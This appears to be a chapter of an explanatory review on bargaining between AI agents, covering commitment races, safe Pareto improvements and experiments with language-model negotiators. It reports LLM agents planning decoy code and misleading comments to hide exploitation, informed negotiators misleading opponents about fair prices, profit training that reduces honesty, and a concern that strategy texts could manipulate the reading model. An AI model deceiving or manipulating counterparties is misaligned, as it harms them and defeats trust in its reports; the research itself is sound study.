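Another possibility is that the ten-dollar game leaves out the information that would settle the division in practice. In Ariel Rubinstein's well-known model, players take turns making offers, and the division depends on how impatient each player is. If the players' impatience is not specified, the ten-dollar game has no definite answer.

### Would capable agents agree on a rule?

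In his 2023 essay, DiGiovanni warns against treating bargaining as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Technology that makes promises credible can solve a Prisoner's Dilemma, but in bargaining it can also make incompatible demands credible.

Very capable agents may not arrive at the same bargaining rule, even though they would presumably arrive at the same arithmetic. DiGiovanni accepts that agents are likely to converge wherever one method is clearly the most effective, but how well a bargaining rule works depends on who is on the other side. An agent that has mostly met opponents who give way will have learned to demand more than one that has mostly met stubborn opponents. The early members of a population can also affect which rules succeed later.

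Agents may also have to bargain over something important long before they are capable enough for their methods to converge.

As described earlier, an agent that waits to see the other's demand can no longer influence it. Even agents that could read everything would therefore still have a reason to limit how much each one's decision depends on the other's.

DiGiovanni doesn't expect greedy demands to be the norm, because more opponents will accept an even split than a lopsided one. He worries that agents with unusual values may find the risk of conflict worth taking. A demand that risks conflict can look like the best choice beforehand, even though conflict is always wasteful in hindsight.

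Yudkowsky was more optimistic about commitment races. He thought they occur only between agents that will, "in some sense, act like idiots" when an opponent appears committed. He had developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that mutual defection was the only option for two highly intelligent agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He suggested being equally suspicious of the idea that whoever commits first gets nine dollars.

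His rule of refusing unfair demands just often enough reduces the damage from the lemonade dispute. Ann thinks Bob deserves $4, so she can accept his demand for $6 slightly less than two thirds of the time, which gives him just under $4 on average. If both follow this rule and decide independently, their demands clash about one time in nine. Each averages about $4, so about $2 of the $10 is wasted. Both do much better than if they always got nothing, but worse than with an even split.

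Others in the discussion doubted that the rule was a general solution. Dai wrote that he had worked on the problem off and on since 2009 without much progress, and that other people seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't have a solution derived from first principles either, and that he was describing properties a solution would need.

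Kokotajlo thought that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but he wasn't confident that people would build such AI systems. Under the standard theories an AI developer might use, an agent should make the best response to whatever its opponent has done. DiGiovanni objected that an agent that harms itself by carrying out a threat isn't necessarily foolish, since committing to the threat may have been worthwhile beforehand.

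The analogy with the Prisoner's Dilemma gives limited support to Yudkowsky's optimism, because two cooperators there don't have to agree on how to divide the gains. Capable agents may well find an outcome better than a clash, but nobody in this debate has shown that they must all settle on the same one.

### Making a clash less costly

Ann and Bob might instead leave their disagreement unsettled and reduce the harm it does them. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory could hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as a war would, without the destruction.

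*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops this idea for people who bargain through representatives. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one side better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the representatives would have played the original game, so the people they represent don't need to predict who would have won.

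This avoids a common difficulty in comparing games. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of choosing between having Alice and Bob play Chicken and giving each of them $5. Whether they would be better off with the $5 depends on how they would have played Chicken.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert with oil. Each country's parliament appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. An unarmed country is open to invasion, so both commissions will raise armies. If both also demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

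The parliaments can improve on this without deciding who should get the desert:

1. Each tells its commission not to raise an army. The commission can still demand the desert by sending the country's leader.
2. Each tells its commission to treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were as bad as war.
3. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the same one. Otherwise, a country could send its army against an unarmed neighbor.

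The commissions now face the same choices as before, and their own rewards are unchanged. If Aliceland would have demanded the desert and Bobbesia would have backed down, that should still happen. But if both would have demanded it, their leaders now argue in the desert without anyone dying.

This reasoning assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never choose a move if another move is better whatever the opponent does, and removing such inferior moves doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. Both assumptions seem reasonable, though a commission that knew the clash was really harmless might be tempted to demand more.

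### Programs that keep their demands and renegotiate the result

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé moved the idea from representatives to program games, and asked whether each player would choose such an improvement individually. They studied renegotiation programs, each of which contains an ordinary program as its default. In the lemonade dispute, Ann's default demands six, and she adds a rule that if the demands clash, both programs should demand three instead. Her renegotiation program works as follows:

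1. It checks whether Bob's program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it runs its default and demands six.
2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it carries out its part. Otherwise, it keeps its default demand.

If Bob's program has the same rule and its default demand is also six, both players get three dollars instead of nothing. If its default demand is four, the demands don't clash and the players split the money 6–4. Ann hasn't lowered her demand or accepted Bob's idea of fairness.

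She can't lose by adding the rule, whatever she believes about Bob's demand. Against any program that Bob might have submitted, her new program gets her the same result as her default if the programs don't renegotiate, and a result at least as good if they do.

This argument assumes that Bob's program won't punish hers for being willing to renegotiate. When no renegotiation takes place, it has to treat her program exactly as it would have treated her default. The model also assumes that the players

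- know each other's payoffs,
- choose their programs independently of each other,
- can read the programs exactly and recognize a renegotiation program, and
- prefer to renegotiate when it makes no difference to their expected payoff.

Ann and Bob could still disagree about what to do after a clash. If Ann proposes five dollars for herself and three for Bob, and he proposes the reverse, their rules don't match and both get nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the difficulty of agreeing on an improvement the safe Pareto improvement (SPI) selection problem.

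DiGiovanni and colleagues make this easier by letting each program propose a whole set of acceptable results. Suppose Ann's program accepts any improvement that gives Bob at most three dollars, and Bob's accepts any that gives Ann at most three. The best result that both accept is three dollars each. If several efficient results remain, the programs choose one using a selection rule, which must be the same for both. Neither player has much reason to fight over the rule, because a player who dislikes it can offset it by proposing a smaller set.

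Each set can also depend on the other player's program. Otherwise, if Ann added a poor result to reach agreement with a stubborn opponent, she might end up with that result against an opponent who would have accepted something better for her.

### The minimum each side can secure

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, players can use programs that guarantee each of them a minimum payoff, and none of them expects to lose by doing so. The minimum is the least that a player receives in any efficient outcome. How much this helps depends on how bad a clash is:

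| Version of the demand game | Each player's payoff from a clash | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Demands from 0 to 10 | $0 | $0 |
| Demands from 1 to 9 | $0 | $1 |
| Demands from 0 to 10, and a clash costs each player $20 | −$20 | $0 |

In the usual version, the guarantee adds nothing, because a 10–0 split is efficient and already leaves one player with nothing. The guarantee helps most when conflict is much worse than surrender. In the last version, each player does at least as well as they would by conceding all ten dollars.

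The second version shows how the players reach the minimum. After a clash, Ann's program also accepts any result that gives Bob exactly one dollar and her at least one. Bob's accepts any result that gives Ann exactly one dollar and him at least one. Both programs therefore accept one dollar each, unless they have already agreed on something better.

Ann risks little by accepting these results, because none of them gives Bob more than the efficient split that is worst for him. She might lose by accepting results that gave him three dollars, because he could then get three by rejecting a split he might otherwise have accepted, with nine dollars for her and one for him. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, for some beliefs the assumptions allow, the players get no more than the minimum, so much of the ten dollars can still go to waste.

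The researcher Lukas Finnveden has since found a weakness in the argument that Bob won't punish Ann for accepting these extra results. *Update for readers*, an online account of the work, explains that if Ann's program accepts them whatever Bob does, he has less to lose by rejecting the results she likes best, since he can still get the minimum. The proposed fix is for Ann to accept the extra results only if Bob doesn't respond by narrowing his own set.

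The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but one of them is doubtful for the programs as originally written. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni says the algorithm should be reworked. The repair looks straightforward to him, but he has not yet confirmed it formally.

### Whether a softer clash invites bolder demands

A less costly clash makes a high demand less risky. In the earlier example, Ann did better with a fixed six than with a certain four dollars only if Bob would give way more than two thirds of the time. If a clash now pays her three dollars instead of nothing, she averages

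6*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 3*p*

This is more than four whenever *p* is above 1/3, and Bob can make the same calculation. Players who would have settled for four dollars may now demand six and so clash more often, which means that softening the clash could leave one or both of them worse off.

DiGiovanni replies that Bob should agree to renegotiate only if Ann's demand is the same as it would have been had he refused, a condition he calls participation independence. The 2024 model satisfies it automatically, because the players choose their programs independently and a renegotiation program makes the same default demand whether or not the other player agrees to renegotiate.

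But Ann might have chosen a higher default because she expected Bob to renegotiate. DiGiovanni gives the example of an agent that demands 60% whether or not the other side renegotiates, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't renegotiate. A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, rules this out. Researchers don't yet know whether bargainers would need to insist on it.

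Bob might also refuse to renegotiate and demand more from anyone known to be willing. DiGiovanni answers that Ann can withhold the fallback from opponents who do this, which leaves them worse off. However, this deters Bob only if he responds to the details of her program, rather than just to whether she renegotiates at all.

### Improvements that don't require reading the other side

Participation independence is hard to verify because Bob needs to know what Ann's program would have demanded if he had submitted something else, not just what it demands now. Checking this is feasible with short programs, but much less so with a person or a large neural network.

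DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might avoid the problem. Ann could design an AI to care slightly more about preventing some harmless event, such as someone making a platinum sphere of an exact size, than about the things she values. An opponent would then do better to threaten to make the sphere, and Ann would lose nothing if the opponent carried out the threat. If she left all the bargaining to the AI, Bob would need to verify only that it had this goal. It is still an open question whether this is enough.

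*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses promises that others can check afterward by watching what the players do, without having to inspect how they chose their moves. The players first play a token game, in which each writes down a move and then reveals it. The written moves have no effect by themselves, but the players have promised to take particular real actions for each combination of them.

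A version of Chicken in Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, shows how this can help. The second player has an extra move, "concede", which always pays that player less than swerving and so normally goes unused. If the first player dares or swerves and the second concedes, the first gets 8 and the second gets nothing. The players use this larger total, along with payments between them, to improve every result:

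| Moves | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For example, if only the first player writes "dare", the second actually concedes and the first pays the second 3. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so each player faces the same strategic choice as before and should play the same way. Neither player ends up worse off, whatever they would have done.

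The same method can't improve the demand game. Suppose Ann and Bob can each demand only four or six. The 6–4 and 4–6 splits use all the money, so neither player can get more in them without the other getting less. The method can only rescale each player's payoffs and add a constant, so if four and six both stay unchanged, a clash must still pay zero.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by bringing in an outsider. Ann and Bob each write down a demand, but they agree to actually demand five dollars each, whatever they write. They then pay each other so that each receives what the written demands would have earned, and give any money left over to whoever holds a ticket. The ticket pays ten dollars if both write six, two dollars if both write four, and otherwise nothing. Ann and Bob sell the ticket to the outsider before they write anything, and split the proceeds.

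In the equilibrium of this game in which both players randomize, each demands six a third of the time. The ticket is then worth

10 × 1/9 + 2 × 4/9 = $2

If the outsider pays that much, Ann and Bob each gain a dollar whatever happens, and their average combined payoff rises from eight dollars to ten. If both write six, they still have a dollar each. The outsider makes an ordinary bet and may lose money.

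The sale also must not affect what the players write. They can't make other commitments beforehand, because they could raise the ticket's price by making a clash more likely. The outsider can't influence their choices, and the price stays hidden until they have finished. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this method can improve almost any game in which the total payoff can vary, if an outsider considers every reasonable outcome possible and will pay something for a ticket with a positive expected value.

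In tests of the methods without outsiders on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player, token games with payments produced improvements far more often than earlier methods did. But payments tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use, because they let players divide the gains in many different ways.

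## How AI negotiators behave when they know more about each other

People wrote the programs in the earlier sections after working out how each would treat the others. Large language models, AI systems that read and write both ordinary text and computer code, can now write such programs and can also bargain in plain English. Researchers have let these models see two kinds of information about an opponent: its code, which determines how it will respond to each move, and its values, such as the highest price it would pay.

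### Programs written by language models

An older contest among human programmers gave little reason to expect readable code to make much difference. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three of the 21 entries ignored the other program's code and chose their moves at random.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can predict how a strategy will behave from its code. They gave twelve models the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right up to 88% of the time. It was still right 84% of the time after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Programs that make random choices were harder to predict.

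An agent that misjudges one program in eight has only partial transparency, even if it can see every line of code. It would have to accept some risk of cooperating with a defector, as the more tolerant programs do in the model by Duclaux and colleagues.

In the main experiment, two agents wrote programs for each other to read. Both ran on Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025. They went through ten cycles of the following steps:

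1. Each agent sees the program its opponent used in the previous cycle, along with the results so far.
2. It describes a strategy in words, then turns the description into a Python program.
3. The two new programs receive each other's current code and play ten rounds of a game.

One game was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets 0. The other game was the Coin Game, in which a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one point for taking a coin of either color and loses two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of the player's own color. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own color.

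All the agents were told to maximize their own score. One group had no other goal, a second was told to maximize its score as cooperatively as possible and without deception, and a third was allowed to mislead the opponent, for example through how its code looked.

A separate language model compared each program with the opponent's previous one and classified the response. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defenses and rarely tried to exploit anyone. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most and were the only ones to use feints often, while purely self-interested agents mixed defense with exploitation. All three types generally scored highest against cooperative agents, who lost a moderate amount to the other two. Deceptive agents, however, did not substantially outscore their opponents.

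In one run of the Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always chose coins by the same simple rule. It planned a program that would use this rule to predict the opponent's next step and choose the best reply. It also planned to add a decoy function and misleading comments so that the program would look like an ordinary coin-chaser. The finished program made the predictions but contained neither the decoy nor the comments, so anyone who read it could have seen what it was doing. It also relied on the opponent's rule from the previous cycle and never looked at the current code, so its predictions would have been wrong if the opponent had changed its rule.

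Programs examined their opponent's code most in the first cycle and much less after that. The agents still responded to each other, but by rewriting their programs between cycles. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat, which needs only the opponent's last move.

It is difficult to say how much the readable code contributed to the cooperation Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner observed, because they did not run a version with hidden code. In a single round, a program has to read the other program's code to predict whether it will cooperate, but over ten rounds it can observe the other's moves. The programs might therefore have cooperated even if their code had been hidden.

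They also used the average payoffs to model a population in which the more successful types become more common. In the Coin Game, the purely self-interested agents took over from every starting mixture. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

The main experiment measured only payoffs, but a side experiment measured how often the agents cooperated. Two DeepSeek-V3 agents separately wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, these programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would have failed here, because the agents did not coordinate on a text. However, the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when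 in doubt, which could explain much of the cooperation without any judgment of similarity.

Both games test the argument for mutual disclosure, that agents that read each other can avoid mutual harm. Neither is a bargaining game, and neither tests what happens when Bob submits "return 9" because he knows Ann will read it.

### Strategies in plain words

*The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a small online tournament posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2025, comes closer to a dispute over money. It invited people to describe a strategy in a few paragraphs of ordinary English. In each round, one strategy is the dictator and divides 60 units between itself and a recipient. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both descriptions and works out the split that the dictator's strategy implies.

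Two entries were unconditional. "Tiger" always keeps all 60, the equivalent of a fixed demand for everything, and "friend-to-all" always splits evenly. As a recipient, Tiger got nothing from four different strategies that took its description into account (*Round 2*, *Round 4*, *Round 15* and *Round 25*). Only friend-to-all, in *Round 14*, gave it 30.

Being openly generous was risky too. A strategy called "hard-line" punishes both selfish strategies and those that are kind to selfish strategies, and in *Round 6* it kept all 60 units when it played friend-to-all. In *Round 31*, "intelligence" did the same, because it shares only with strategies whose choices depend on the other player's strategy. But "anti-exploiter", which shares with anyone who seems cooperative, split evenly with friend-to-all in *Round 33*. The proof-based program PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators,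 much as hard-line does.

Conditional strategies reached agreement with each other in several rounds, including *Round 1*, *Round 13* and *Round 29*, which all ended 30–30. But agreement could depend on a judgment call. In *Round 8*, Claude had to decide whether anti-exploiter was "overly generous" by hard-line's standards. It reasoned that anti-exploiter's condition was broad but real, and awarded an even split. A stricter reader might have given anti-exploiter nothing. Writing strategies in plain language avoids the problem of exact matching, but nobody can be sure how the other side's reader will interpret a vague phrase.

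A commenter predicted that the tournament would become a contest to write text that manipulates the model regardless of the opponent's strategy. Someone replied that a human reviewer rejects entries that clearly try this. An AI that reads its opponent's instructions may follow them, so two companies whose agents exchanged strategies would need their own protection.

The rules also don't let the recipient refuse, which would be its main defense. Tiger therefore keeps all 60 whenever it is the dictator, as it did against "conditional-cooperator" in *Round 36*. Other strategies can punish tiger only when it is their turn to divide. In the demand game, by contrast, Ann can refuse a demand for nine.

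### What a reservation price reveals

Most of the other experiments disclose values, such as the most a buyer would pay. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent shopping for someone who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The agent needs the higher figure to know when to walk away, but a seller who learned it would ask for more.

A reservation price reveals less than a program would. If Ann learns that Bob's lowest acceptable price is $40, she knows that he could accept $41, but his program might reject any offer below $45. In these experiments, no agent chooses a binding rule expecting the other side to read it. The experiments show how agents use knowledge of the stakes, but give only indirect evidence of how they would use knowledge of each other's decision procedures.

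Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, mostly with copies of the same model on both sides. In their bargaining game, a seller has a private cost and a buyer has a private value, both between 20 and 100, and the two take turns to propose a price or respond. There were three levels of disclosure:

- **Least:** each agent knows only its own figure.
- **Coarse:** both also learn that some price would benefit them both.
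- **Full:** both learn the exact cost and value.

The researchers scored each negotiation by whether the agents agreed and how evenly they shared the gain. For a cost *c*, a value *v* and an agreed price *p*, the score is

4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*) / (*v* − *c*)²

and it is zero if there is no deal. Suppose Bob's cost is $40 and the item is worth $50 to Ann, so they are again dividing ten dollars. At a price of $45 each gains five, and the score is 4 × 5 × 5 / 100, or 1. At $43 Bob gains three and Ann seven, for a score of 0.84. At $41 the score is only 0.36. A low average can therefore mean that many deals failed or that many were lopsided.

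When the agents could exchange up to six messages, the effect of moving from coarse to full disclosure varied enormously:

| Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Seven of the ten models did better with full disclosure, while GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.7 did worse. Each figure averages only 30 negotiations, so GPT-6 Sol's small change is less certain than Grok 4.7's large drop.

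### Demanding more and still getting a deal

When disclosure went from coarse to full, Grok 4.7's agents went from agreeing 80% of the time to always agreeing, but the average score of their deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, so failed negotiations did not cause the drop. Sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they made the opening offer and 17.4% when the buyer did.

The opening move was so valuable partly because of the rules. The last message could only accept or reject an offer, and the message limit was always even. Whoever spoke first could therefore make the final offer, which the other side could not counter.

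With a limit of two messages, the game is an ultimatum game. GPT-5.1 sellers who made the offer took 68.8% of the gain under coarse disclosure and 97.3% under full disclosure. When the buyer made the offer, full disclosure cut the sellers' share from 27.4% to 0.4%. Full disclosure hurt the responder because a proposer who knows the other side's limit no longer has to leave a margin for error.

Human responders often refuse such offers, as the earlier experiments showed, but these agents had instructions to maximize their own expected payoff and ignore fairness. An agent that follows those instructions accepts any offer above zero.

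Several models reached much fairer deals when they could exchange more messages. Under full disclosure, GPT-6 Sol's completed deals averaged a fairness score of 0.06 with two messages and 0.83 with six. Claude Opus 5.5's average rose from 0.24 to 0.92. This is a little surprising, because the side that speaks first still controls the final offer and delay carries no penalty.

GPT-5.1 tried to use that control. In six-message bargaining, its negotiations reached a final offer in 17 of 30 cases under full disclosure and 5 of 30 under coarse disclosure. In 13 of those 17 cases, the agent asked for more than in its previous proposal, although most people would expect concessions as a deadline approaches.

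Full disclosure helped most when the possible gain was small and a deal was hard to find. Erdogan and colleagues also paired four different models with each other. With full disclosure, every pair scored higher when the possible gain was small, but all three pairs that included GPT-5.1 scored lower when the possible gain was large.

The same researchers also tested disclosing information to one side without telling the other. In the two-message game, sellers who learned the buyer's value gained from it if they made the offer. If the buyer made the offer, the sellers' gains were no higher than under coarse disclosure for nine of the ten models, though the comparison isn't perfect because the buyers also knew less than they did under coarse disclosure. A responder that can only accept or refuse a price already knows everything it needs to maximize its own payoff.

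### Demanding more and losing the deal

Agents did lose deals in a third-party auction. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time and can't revise it. The auction matches the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, as long as the bid is at least the asking price. Each pair trades at the midpoint of their two prices. With coarse disclosure, the agents know how the buyers rank by value and how the sellers rank by cost, and with full disclosure they know the exact values and costs.

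A buyer who values an item at $50 is matched with a seller whose cost is $40. If the buyer bids $48 and the seller asks $42, they trade at $45. If each knows the other's value or cost and tries to get $7 of the $10 surplus, the buyer bids $43 and the seller asks $47, so they don't trade. This is the demand game again, because their demands total $14 and only $10 is available.

Nine of the ten models realized less of the possible gain under full disclosure, sometimes much less:

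| Model | Share of possible gain, coarse disclosure | Share of possible gain, full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Ranking the prices still paired the right buyers with the right sellers. If all the profitable pairs had traded, they would have captured more than 99% of the possible gain. But with every model, sellers asked for more above their cost, and with nearly every model, buyers offered less relative to their value. The losses were greatest where even the least profitable worthwhile trade had a large gain, because buyers and sellers had more to divide.

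The effect of full disclosure on Claude Opus 5.5 agents depended heavily on the rules. With six messages to negotiate, they divided the gain almost evenly, but in a one-shot auction, full disclosure led them to lose nearly a third of the possible gain.

In a further test with four models, the auctioneer announced that only one side knew the exact figures, and that side still got a larger share than under coarse disclosure. This doesn't contradict the case for not looking, because all six agents submit their prices at once, so nobody can commit to a price first and rely on an informed opponent to give way.

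### Who should receive the information

In a third setting, two agents barter two kinds of goods, each holding more of what the other prefers. Coarse disclosure reveals which good the other agent prefers, and full disclosure reveals by how much. GPT-6 Sol's agents achieved 97.7% of the possible total gain with coarse disclosure and 90.8% with full disclosure. Knowing the exact values let an agent find trades that the other would still accept but would lose more from than the first gained. When the second agent had more such opportunities, full disclosure raised its gain by 11 percentage points and lowered the first agent's by more than 22.

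Disclosure helped weaker negotiators. Claude Sonnet 5's agents rose from 72.1% to 85.6%, and both sides gained. Finding a good trade is much harder with ten goods than with two, and nine of the ten models did better with full disclosure when there were ten goods.

Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator, another copy of the same model instructed to maximize the total gain. It proposed a trade that each agent could privately accept or reject. The mediator did best when it had the exact values, coming close to the maximum gain. Agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with coarse disclosure. This suggests that a mediator could use sensitive information without revealing it to the other side. However, the mediator also had a different goal from the negotiators, which may explain part of the difference in results.

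### Understanding the other side without gaining from it

A negotiator who knows what the other side wants should be able to trade terms they care little about for ones they value. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents negotiating over a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery time, color and warranty, and each agent had its own randomly assigned priorities. The researchers gave the buyer, the seller, both or neither a ranked list of the other's main priorities, and ran 100 negotiations for each case with Qwen3-235B.

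In the results below, 0 means a deal no better than walking away and 1 means the agent's ideal contract:

| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained. The seller seems to have lost a little, though the loss is small enough to be partly chance. When only the buyer had the list, the results barely changed.

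Cosentino and colleagues examined the reasoning the agents wrote before each offer and found that informed buyers had identified the seller's main priorities with more than 70% accuracy by the middle of the negotiation. But when an agent moved its offer toward what it believed the other side wanted, it usually gained nothing on its own priorities in return. Sellers gave way especially often. When the two sides preferred different options for features such as the model or the interior, the buyer got its preferred option in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior didn't get a noticeably higher price.

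The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either agent cared about price. The researchers then required both agents to name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. This didn't make the deals more efficient, and when both sides were informed, failures rose from 13% to 20%.

The informed seller did poorly because it used its information badly. Its concessions were not best responses, and a more skillful seller could have done better with the same list. Reading hurt Ann because Bob set a trap with his fixed nine, but this buyer set no trap. Neyman's theorem applies to players who use their information well, so it does not cover these agents.

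### When the side that knows less gets more

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) varied whether the buyer and seller knew each other's reservation price. They haggled over cheap groceries such as rice and soap for up to six rounds. In each round, both submitted a price and a message at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's price reached the seller's. Five models each played 80 negotiations in each of four conditions: both sides informed, only the buyer informed, only the seller informed, and neither informed.

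Bargaining theory predicts that the informed side should get most of the gain. In fact, the uninformed side got more with every model:

| Model | Uninformed buyer's share, seller informed | Uninformed seller's share, buyer informed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

When both sides were informed, the split was close to even. Almost all the negotiations ended in a deal, so the agents rarely missed a trade because they lacked information.

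Miceli-Barone and colleagues think the uninformed side benefited from a more extreme opening price. Their rice example shows how this could happen. The seller's limit is between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose the actual limits are $1.65 and $2.55. An informed buyer has no reason to open below $1.65, since the seller can't accept less. An uninformed buyer might open at $1.20, in case the seller's limit is that low. If the informed seller opens at $2.55 and they meet halfway, the price is about $1.88, and the buyer gets 75% of the gain.

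This resembles Schelling's advantage for a bargainer who can't hear the other side, but the uninformed agents neither chose their ignorance nor committed to a demand. The result depends on the informed opponent treating an unrealistic opening price as a serious starting point. An opponent that ignored that price and held firm at $2.10 would remove the advantage. Many current models might not do that, so ignorance could help in practice, for a reason that has little to do with the theory.

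### Training for profit

The informed agents also tried to mislead their opponents. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their honesty on a scale where 0 meant outright lies, 2 meant withholding information without lying, and 4 meant openness even when it hurt the agent. When only one side was informed, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 with every model. In one negotiation between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a seller whose limit was $1.29 offered $1.95 as a "fair price". The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting on average, but the informed agents still got the smaller share.

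The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for its own share of the gain. Training the buyer moved the price in its favor by about 45% of the available gain when it was tested under the same information condition as in training. Training the seller moved the price the other way by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. Training also reduced honesty, by about 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers. With one method, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money on average by agreeing.

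Training both sides together produced agents that favored the seller rather than splitting the gains evenly. They also closed fewer deals, and their combined gain fell by as much as 14% of what was available. Their messages remained bland and polite while their offers went past the other side's limit.

The honesty scores rely on another language model's judgment, unlike the changes in price. Together, these results are a reason to distrust an AI negotiator's own account of how it will bargain. The agents had no way to check each other's programs, so the experiments can't show whether verified code would have made training for profit less damaging.

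*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) comes a little closer to testing what happens when agents disclose how they bargain. It reports 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between AI agents whose instructions stated how patient each side was. Among the factors varied, these stated figures explained 90% of the variation in how the agents divided the gain. A company can choose its agent's figure for its effect on the bargain, much as Schelling's buyer chose his bet, even if the figure doesn't match what delay really costs the company. The best figure depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling. Liang and Xu did not vary whether the other side could see the figure, so the effect may come from the agent's own patience, from the opponent's knowledge of it, or from both.
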